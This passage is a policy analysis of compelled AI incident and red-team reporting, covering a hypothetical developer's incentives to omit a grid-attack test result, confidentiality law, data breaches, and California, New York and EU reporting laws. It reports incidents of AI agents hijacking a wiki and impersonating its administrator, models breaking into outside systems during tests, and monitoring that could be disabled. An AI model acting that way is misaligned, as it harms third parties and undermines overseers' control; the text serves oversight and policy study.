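Imagine that Larkfield's managers are deciding whether to leave the grid result out of a compulsory report. Assume that:

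- reporting the result would lead officials to press for a delay costing $100 million in profit
- if Larkfield omits the result, the government has a 10 percent chance of finding out
- if the government finds out, it has a 20 percent chance of securing a conviction
- a judge would impose the maximum fine

The expected fine is the chance of discovery, multiplied by the chance of conviction after discovery, multiplied by the fine. Here that is 0.10 × 0.20 × $10,000, or $200. Larger fines would have the following effects:

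| Fine | Expected fine at the same odds |
|---|---|
| $10,000, the maximum in section 705 | $200 |
| $100,000, the maximum in the House bill | $2,000 |
| $10.25 million, DuPont's penalty | $205,000 |
| $5 billion | $100 million |

At these odds, a fine would have to reach $5 billion for the expected fine to equal the $100 million Larkfield gained by omitting the result. A general federal sentencing law probably lets a judge fine a convicted company more than section 705 specifies, up to $200,000 or twice its gain. Twice Larkfield's gain is $200 million, which makes the expected fine only $4 million.

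Better detection would do more to deter omissions. If the government had a 50 percent chance of finding the omission and an 80 percent chance of then securing a conviction, a fine of $250 million would be enough. Officials could improve these odds by requiring companies to preserve logs, protecting employees who report omissions, or testing models themselves.

Discovery can also be expensive without a conviction. If customers and government agencies canceled contracts worth $2 billion in profit after learning of the omission, a 10 percent chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of $200 million, and Larkfield would do better to report. This holds only if customers find out, and they may not if the agency keeps its dealings with Larkfield confidential.

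Executives also risk prison, and would receive only a small part of the $100 million. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison, compared with one year for willful refusal under section 705, so someone who wanted to protect the company would be more likely to answer narrowly than to invent a number. The official who certifies a BIS survey vouches only for what they know, so they also have a reason not to ask the red team many questions.

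These figures apply to a company that considers only money. Many managers would report the result because the law requires it, or because they are worried about power grids. But a reporting system also has to work for less scrupulous companies, and $200 will not influence them.

### Tests that a company never runs

A duty to report bad findings can also discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose Larkfield is considering another cyber test that would cost $1 million, and its managers think finding and fixing a weakness early would be worth $20 million on average. Without a reporting duty, Larkfield would run the test for an expected gain of $19 million. With the duty, it also expects a 30 percent chance of a bad result that leads to a $100 million delay, an expected cost of $30 million. The test now has an expected loss of $11 million, so the managers skip it. They have obeyed the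 law, but neither they nor the government learns of any weakness the test would have found.

The complaints that led to the EPA's amnesty are evidence of this incentive to avoid testing, although the companies had an interest in lower penalties. The calculation also omits some reasons for a developer to test. Customers may demand results, and a court may hold a company responsible for a danger it should have found. The incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest for rare, severe dangers that customers do not ask about.

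A duty to test stops firms from choosing not to investigate their products' risks. Congress included one in the chemical law alongside section 8(e), on the principle that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data on their products. The EPA can require tests by rule or agreement and, since a 2016 amendment, by order. Biden's AI order, by contrast, required developers to report red-team results but did not tell them which tests to run.

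For Larkfield, a testing rule might specify ten attempts on a standard simulated grid, with safeguards removed and eight hours for each attempt. Every developer would have to report all ten results, including failures. Officials could then compare the results, and a developer would gain nothing by avoiding the test. Filing would also be less embarrassing, because companies with good results would have to file too.

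A company could still do the required test badly, for example by assigning staff too inexperienced to get the best performance from the model. The test might also become obsolete as models improve. And no list can cover a danger that its writers did not expect, so an agency would still need developers to report surprises from other tests. Companies would still have a reason not to run those extra tests unless the agency treated them more leniently when they reported what they found.

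### What AI developers have disclosed voluntarily

No public study has measured how well AI developers answered the BIS survey of 2024. The nearest evidence is about their voluntary promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, sharing information and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point whenever they found a public document from the company showing that it had kept its promise by the end of 2024.

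The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study is better evidence that the public could not check the companies' promises than that companies broke them. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and some of the 16 companies did not primarily develop models, so the low score for protecting weights does not prove that companies left them unprotected. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and public reports on what each company has done to keep them.

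A company can also change its own promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company could not rewrite a legal duty on its own, although it could lobby Congress to do so.

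Reviewers with access to a company's private documents can learn more. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed an internal version of the report for METR. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

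The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and from these the reviewers concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had publicly admitted that its monitoring missed some activity by AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It left the specific weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data for future models. This precaution was sensible, and Anthropic was open about it, but an official who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

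Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's document and did not inspect the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing. After hearing its comments, the reviewers made only small changes that did not alter their conclusions. For an earlier risk report, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic kept from the public.

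Anthropic withheld much more from readers of a later assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

An answer can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two and that it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both 1.2 and 1.97 are less than two, but an official deciding whether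 a developer was approaching a dangerous threshold would want to know which it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Neither the study of White House commitments nor METR's reviews can show how companies would answer under compulsion. The study relied on what companies chose to publish, and METR reviewed one company that had invited it in and could refuse its requests. A legal duty might produce fuller answers, because companies could no longer freely decide what to leave out, but it might also make the answers more guarded, because lawyers would write them with prosecutors and competitors in mind.

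A legal deadline would probably help most when a company knows about an incident but has not disclosed it. In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at times impersonating its administrator. OpenAI had apparently known for many months, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed incidents before it had found them all. On July 30 it reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. To find these cases quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)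 explains that in August, staff gathering records for METR noticed a group that the search had missed. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of the setup error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later retreated from that claim, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The setup error was real, but it left open why the models had attacked the systems they found. The records themselves, or at least an account that separated the facts from the company's explanation, would have served officials better.

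After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which its Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A law requiring companies to report the incidents they know about would not have made Anthropic report the fourth in July, because it did not yet know about it. That would also have required a duty to search its records thoroughly and someone outside the company asking to see them.

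## How compelled information has been protected, shared and lost

A company cannot control what happens to its answer after the government receives it. Suppose Larkfield responds to a section 705 survey by sending BIS its full red-team report, including the steps its model took to reach the controls of the simulated grid. BIS might publish the report, release it to a newspaper that requests it, or share it with another part of the government, such as the FTC or a committee of Congress. Hackers might steal it. BIS might also misuse it, for example by using an answer given for an industry study to decide whether Larkfield gets an export license.

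American secrecy laws deal mostly with publication and offer much less protection against the other dangers:

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705's confidentiality clause | Publication, and perhaps sharing | The government can lift it for national defense |
| Trade Secrets Act | Publication and leaks by officials | It permits any disclosure that another law authorizes |
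| Trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information Act | Publication at an outsider's request | It lets an agency keep a secret but does not make it do so |
| A lawsuit before release | Publication | The company has to learn of the release in time |
| Legal limits on use, as in the census law | Misuse and sharing | Section 705 has none |
| Encryption, and deleting old files | Theft | Agencies often need to keep and read the information |

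### Laws against publication

The U.S. Code bars officials from disclosing information obtained through section 705 if the President considers it confidential or the company asked for confidential treatment. Larkfield would not strictly need to ask, because BIS considers every survey answer confidential.

The President can lift this protection by finding that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*, the President has delegated this power to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs the bureau. The head of the agency that collected the information therefore decides whether to release it. Neither the statute nor the bureau's rules require the agency to warn the company.

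If Larkfield's model had reached the grid controls through an unknown flaw in software that real power companies use, BIS would have a good reason to use the exception to tell those companies. But the exception would also cover much weaker reasons for disclosure, and judges usually defer to the government about national defense.

The Trade Secrets Act covers more information. It bars federal employees from revealing business secrets they learned through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. An official convicted of violating it loses the job and can go to prison for up to a year. The act applies even when a company supplied the information voluntarily, so Larkfield would have some protection if it answered a telephone request that section 705 did not cover.

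The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For 45 years, many courts held that commercial information a company had been forced to supply was protected only if its release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

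In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received in food-stamp sales. The department refused, lost at trial and did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case. The Court ruled for the grocers, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. BIS gives one to everyone it surveys, so Larkfield would probably meet the test either way.

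In newer cases, companies still have to show some harm from disclosure. A 2016 amendment, which did not apply to the grocers' case, lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered this amendment after the journalist Charles Seife requested a drugmaker's application files. According to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, the harm need not be substantial.

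Larkfield's training method would probably count as a trade secret under the exemption, but its test results probably would not. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, two federal appeals courts limit trade secrets to information about how a company makes something. In a case about airbags, one of those courts held that the features and performance of the finished product did not qualify.

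The grid result could still qualify as confidential commercial information. Courts have applied that label to a bank's assessments of its own compliance and to safety reports from a nonprofit nuclear institute. But in 2023 an appeals court held that the information itself must be commercial, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. A requester could argue that three successful attacks in ten is a fact about public safety. Larkfield also could not claim confidentiality for any result it had already published.

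None of this would help if BIS wanted to release the report. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Chrysler, the carmaker, had to report on its employment practices because it sold to the government. In May 1975 a defense agency told the company that outsiders had asked for documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected, but the agency announced that it would release the documents in five days, and Chrysler sued on the fifth day.

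The company could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal law. But the Court said that a judge could review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies must act, and that a release that violated the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful. The government argued that its own regulations authorized the release. The Court rejected this defense because Congress had not authorized the Labor Department to make such regulations, and the department had adopted them without inviting public comment.

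Companies that sue to prevent a release now ordinarily rely on this argument, according to the Department of Justice (2004). Since 1987 an executive order has also required agencies, in most cases, to notify companies before releasing information the companies have marked as confidential. This notice would give Larkfield time to go to court before publication, which is much better than seeking compensation afterward, as Monsanto could. The right to notice offers no protection against anonymous leaks or hacking, which happen without warning.

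BIS could also reveal a secret by publishing a total. Suppose only Larkfield and one competitor reported training runs, and BIS announced that together they had used 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Larkfield could subtract its own 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and learn that its competitor had used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This could easily happen in a survey of frontier developers because there are so few of them, though it rarely happens in a survey of 500 manufacturers.

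### Sharing within the government

The best-known dispute about sharing began with an FTC antitrust investigation of the St. Regis Paper Company. The FTC could not get the company's census reports from the Census Bureau, so in 1959 it ordered St. Regis to produce its own file copies, along with other material. The census form had promised that a report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation".

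The FTC could have asked the company the same questions. A census official later recalled that FTC investigators preferred census forms because they expected companies to have answered honestly under a promise of secrecy (Anderson and Seltzer, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, 2005). The promise therefore made the forms more useful as evidence against those companies.

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company by six votes to three. The majority held that the census law restricted only the officials who received the reports and did not protect copies in a company's own files. Neither the promise of confidentiality on the form nor a presidential proclamation could change that. Justice Black, dissenting, accused the government of "picayunish haggling" over its own promise. The majority read the statute accurately,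 but Black better understood how a company would read the promise.

In June 1961, before the decision, the Census Bureau's director told the Justice Department that some of the largest companies had stopped reporting for a few of the bureau's basic statistics. He blamed the attempts to obtain the file copies that companies kept of their census reports, though he was arguing for the bureau's interests and gave no count. Congress changed the law in October 1962. *Title 13*, the bureau's governing statute, now makes file copies "immune from legal process" and bars their use as evidence without the company's consent. The FTC can still demand the underlying facts from the company, but it cannot use the census report to get them.

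A less visible dispute had ended badly for oil companies a few years earlier. The Interior Department's Bureau of Mines collected oil statistics through voluntary forms, on which a company could tick a box refusing permission to disclose its data. In February 1957 the Justice Department asked to inspect and copy all of Interior's petroleum files for a price-fixing investigation. Interior at first refused to hand over the confidential reports, but gave in that September.

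The officials who coordinated federal statistics could not stop this. The 1942 law against duplicate questionnaires also let one agency give confidential information to another if the second agency had the power to demand it under criminal penalty. The Justice Department said its access to grand jury subpoenas met that condition. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in May 1958. That November, Peyton Stapp, one of the statistics officials, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". A judge acquitted the companies in 1960, and Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the data affected the trial.

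The Justice Department took a similar position in 1991, when it said that the Energy Information Administration had to give company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use. In 2002 Congress passed a general law protecting information that agencies collect for exclusively statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality. That law would cover a survey that produced only industry averages, but not a report that officials would use to judge the danger of Larkfield's model.

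Section 705 is unclear about whether agencies may share confidential information with each other. It bars officials from having such information "published or disclosed", and passing a report to another agency could count as disclosing it. But from 1953 to 1992, a paragraph in the section on price-control records explicitly banned disclosure "to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The FTC could argue that Congress knew how to forbid sharing between agencies and did not do so for ordinary surveys.

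Larkfield probably could not keep its report secret even if BIS refused to share it. Section 705 has no equivalent of the 1962 census amendment, so by the reasoning in *St. Regis* its confidentiality clause restricts officials but does not protect Larkfield's own files. The FTC, which was already sending demands to AI companies in October 2026, could order Larkfield to produce its copy. A person injured by the model could also seek it in a lawsuit.

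Congress has sometimes barred the use of accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The majority in *St. Regis* cited two such laws, covering railroads and motor carriers. A similar clause for AI incidents would address much of Hoefer's concern that candid reports help plaintiffs, but it would not necessarily stop prosecutors or regulators from using the reports.

Congress can usually obtain confidential information from an agency. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a House subcommittee wanted data on natural gas reserves that Ashland had given to the commission. Ashland sued to stop the transfer, citing the FTC Act, which barred the commission from making trade secrets public. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed the transfer because giving the data to a subcommittee did not make it public, and Ashland had not shown that the transfer would lead to publication.

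The same court went further in *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), holding that the commission could not use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold documents from Congress. Judges had to presume that committees would handle such material responsibly. The rule is reasonable for a court that does not want to supervise Congress, but it leaves a company with little protection if a committee mishandles its documents. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator who read out Larkfield's method of attack on the Senate floor would face no legal penalty.

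### Two intrusions

Chemical plants in the United States had to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept the answers in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which an intruder got into in January 2024. CISA had lost the power to demand this information in July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority lapse, but it still held what the plants had already submitted. The answers to the miners' survey were safer because the settlement required the government to destroy them.

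The intruder entered through an Ivanti device that gave staff remote access. On January 19, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. The intruder installed a program for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days, according to a CISA advisory quoted by Security Affairs.

A letter from CISA (2024) to the companies lists what the intruder may have reached between January 23 and 26:

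- surveys of the chemicals at each site, known as Top-Screens
- assessments of each plant's weaknesses
- site security plans
- information submitted for vetting staff
- user accounts

CISA's investigation found no sign that data had left the system or that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device. The Record reported that CISA had encrypted the data and said the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency still could not rule out theft and had notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people.

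The notice came in June, almost five months after the January intrusion. News of an attack on CISA had appeared in March, and the Department of Homeland Security sent Congress a supplementary notice in April, according to a follow-up letter from Senator Charles Grassley. A plant manager who learned only in June that someone might have read the site's security plan had lost almost five months in which to change it.

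In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a Microsoft cryptographic key to forge proof of identity and read email at about 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Commerce Secretary Raimondo was among the victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated, reported in 2024 that the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

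The board gave no similar figure for the Commerce Department and did not report that the hackers had obtained any industrial survey answers. The breach therefore shows that a foreign intelligence operation could read the email of the official responsible for BIS, but not that it obtained companies' compelled reports. BIS collects survey answers through a separate electronic system, but Larkfield's answer would lose that protection if an official attached it to an email.

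Collecting reports in one place also makes it more likely that all of them will be stolen at once. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2 percent chance each year that hackers will steal its description of its own security. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five descriptions are stolen in the same year is 0.02<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 300 million. If BIS holds all five and has a 1 percent chance of a serious intrusion, the probability rises to about one in 100. The first figure is too low, because the developers use some of the same software and their real risks are not independent. But breaking into one government system would still be much easier than breaking into five companies.

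### Using reports for attack

An agency can misuse a report without showing it to anyone else. Section 705 sets no rules for how BIS itself may use the answers it collects. BIS's export control staff could read Larkfield's survey answers about its foreign customers and then question its export licenses, without publishing or disclosing anything. The census law, by contrast, forbids officials to use a company's report for anything except statistics.

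The most serious allegation of misuse concerns China. Since September 2021, companies that supply software and network equipment in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. A flaw is most useful to an attacker before the company has fixed it, and few companies can produce a fix in two days. The rule also restricts what researchers may publish about a flaw before a fix exists, and whom they may tell abroad.

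There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see these reports. The rule requires the ministry to pass them to the national computer emergency center and to a center run by the police. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that the emergency center shared flaw reports with partners including the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency) and a security company with links to the military.

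The government also enforces the duty. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business who had found the Log4j flaw, one of the most serious in years, reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

The evidence that spies have used the reports in attacks is weaker. Microsoft said in November 2022 that hackers based in China had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and that this probably reflected the new rule. The timing fits, but those hackers were improving anyway, and defenders were getting better at noticing them. No public evidence links a particular attack to a flaw that a company reported under the rule. Chinese intelligence probably uses some of the reports, since it has access to them and obvious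 reasons to use them, but this is an inference.

The United States has a milder form of the same conflict. Under a process the White House published in 2017, federal agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and military use. The NSA takes part in that process, and its director decides which AI models Executive Order 14409 covers. If Larkfield lets the government test its model, it may reveal new methods of attack to an agency whose work includes attacking foreign networks, and the order does not forbid the agency to learn from them.

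### How much harm an AI leak would do

Larkfield's compute total, the description of how it protects its model weights, and its working method of attacking the grid would all count as confidential in a BIS survey. The harm from losing them would be very different:

| What leaks | Who gains most | What Larkfield can do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Competitors guessing at its plans | Very little, but the figure soon becomes old news |
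| Description of weight security | Someone trying to steal the weights | Change its defenses, if it learns of the leak in time |
| Working method of attack | Anyone who wants to attack a power grid | Block the method on its own model, but not elsewhere |

Competitors might pay for Larkfield's compute total in April, while the training run is still under way. By September the model is on sale, and outsiders can estimate the figure. Ordinary secrecy laws suit this kind of information because the harm from a leak is commercial and a court could compensate Larkfield for it.

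A description of weight security is dangerous as long as it remains accurate. A thief might learn from it which employees can copy the weights and which computers nobody monitors. Larkfield could correct those weaknesses within weeks, but moving the weights to a better-designed system might take many months. If the thief stole the weights first, the loss would be permanent. A notice that arrived five months late, as CISA's did, would be nearly useless.

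The method of attack could do the most harm if it leaked, mostly to people other than Larkfield. Larkfield could train its own model to refuse the instructions behind the attack, but it could not retrain competitors' models or open ones. Researchers showed in 2023 that text which defeated the safeguards of open models often worked on closed models too. If the method relied on a flaw in grid software, an attacker might not need a model at all. Imprisoning the responsible official for a year would not make the method secret again.

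Officials can learn much of what they need without holding the method. A result such as "three successes in ten attempts, with safeguards removed" shows them how serious the danger is and gives an attacker almost no help. If they need the details to check the result or warn power companies, they could read them at Larkfield's offices. Section 705 already allows something close to this for existing documents. A company can keep its records where they are if it and the government agree on a statement of their contents, but the government can refuse this arrangement.

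In their comments on the 2024 rule, developers requested safeguards including secure handling of their answers and a limit on how those answers could be used. BIS could have written both into its own rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a new exemption from public-records requests, which only Congress can create. Only Congress could stop the FTC from demanding a developer's own copy of what it had told BIS.

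## Reporting duties written for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that specify which developers must report, which events trigger a report and which office receives it. None of these laws depends on a link to national defense, and they settle in advance most of the points that Section 705 leaves open. Section 705 does not define an AI incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or limit what BIS may do with the answers, and Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. Lawmakers writing the newer laws had to choose the triggers before they had seen many incidents, and California's are so narrow that the best-known incidents of 2026 probably fall outside them.

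### An early design

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers regularly report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society who could act on it. Developers would describe how they build and deploy their models, what risks they have found, and what they are doing about them. The amount of detail would depend on the recipient. Larkfield might send a government office its full account of the grid attack, tell other developers only which kind of safeguard had failed, and ask an independent power engineer whether the simulation was realistic.

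The new laws contain parts of this design. All of them let developers send information to a government office without having to publish it, and the European law also gives independent experts a role. None requires developers to warn one another about flaws, although a competitor may be the only company that can check its own model for the same flaw.

### The main laws compared

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The terms below come from the bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but the table shows only its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

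| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
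| Routine reports | Public risk summary at release; confidential summary about internal use every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Notice that a model will pass the threshold; technical documentation on request |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
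| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and delete data they no longer need |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Illinois has a similar law.

### California

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a group of experts to propose a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers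 design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence about the risks, and gives officials some ability to check it. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the state office that receives reports under the law, and another has joined Anthropic.

Larkfield would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and uses outside testers. It would not have to tell California about its training run in March. After the model reached the simulated grid's controls in July, Larkfield could keep the result private until the September release. It would then have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

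The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The danger must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An autonomous attack on a real power grid could easily qualify. But a summary might mention only "advanced cyber capability" and leave out the three successes in ten attempts. Larkfield could also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, if it described the kind of material it removed and kept the full text for five years.

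Officials might hear about the danger sooner if Larkfield's own staff used the model before its release. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it can set its own reasonable schedule instead. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send, unless its own framework commits it to making one.

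The duty to report incidents covers all developers of frontier models, large or small, but only four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gets unauthorized access to model weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

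If a thief copied all of Larkfield's weights, Larkfield would therefore have no duty to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt. The list also helps explain why California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. The agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Anthropic's 20 visa applications would probably not qualify either.

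The state has opened an online portal for reports from developers and the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal but doesn't give the number of reports received. The first official summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027. It could be almost empty because the reporting triggers are so narrow, even though the governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

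SB 53's penalties also have a gap, because the civil fine applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A new laboratory with billions in investment but few customers would have to report an incident, but the law sets no fine if it fails to do so. The maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of Larkfield's revenue.

Late amendments weakened the original bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made risk assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Confidentiality may have been a reasonable concession, because an assessment of internal use could describe unreleased models and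 gaps in a company's monitoring, but the smaller fine is harder to defend for companies of this size.

Publication has at least let outsiders check whether developers keep their own promises. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue, so the group could do little more than complain publicly.

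By August, OpenAI itself was asking for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that defeated companies' security measures. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) noted that he was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

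The state's recommendations, published on November 18, include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing both during training and before release. California would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, also co-wrote the 2024 reporting design. Newsom had already signed two laws on independent reviewers, one creating a framework for organizations that assess models and the other a registry of AI auditors. Most of the new recommendations would need legislation. If lawmakers adopted them, California would set the rules itself instead of trusting developers and checking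 some of their claims.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gaps. It improves on California's law mainly in timing and administration.

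A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore cannot delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision about what happened.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years that names contacts for officials and, if the company is private, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. Large developers share the cost of running the office. The office itself can fine a developer $1,000 for each day a statement is missing, after notice and a hearing. The larger fines, such as those for failing to report an incident, require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

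The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to report what a company did after an incident. It could therefore ask for more detail about the incidents the law already covers. If it tried to require reports of near-misses, a developer could argue that only the legislature can change the definition of an incident.

California and New York let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own reporting rules, even if the standard appears only in guidance. A developer that chose this option would violate state law if it departed from the guidance. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 could therefore become binding for those developers, if a state judged it strict enough. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California would not, so its emergency officials might learn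 less about incidents than they do now.

Neither law adequately addresses how officials may use a report. California's office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company. Neither law stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy of a report.

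### The European Union

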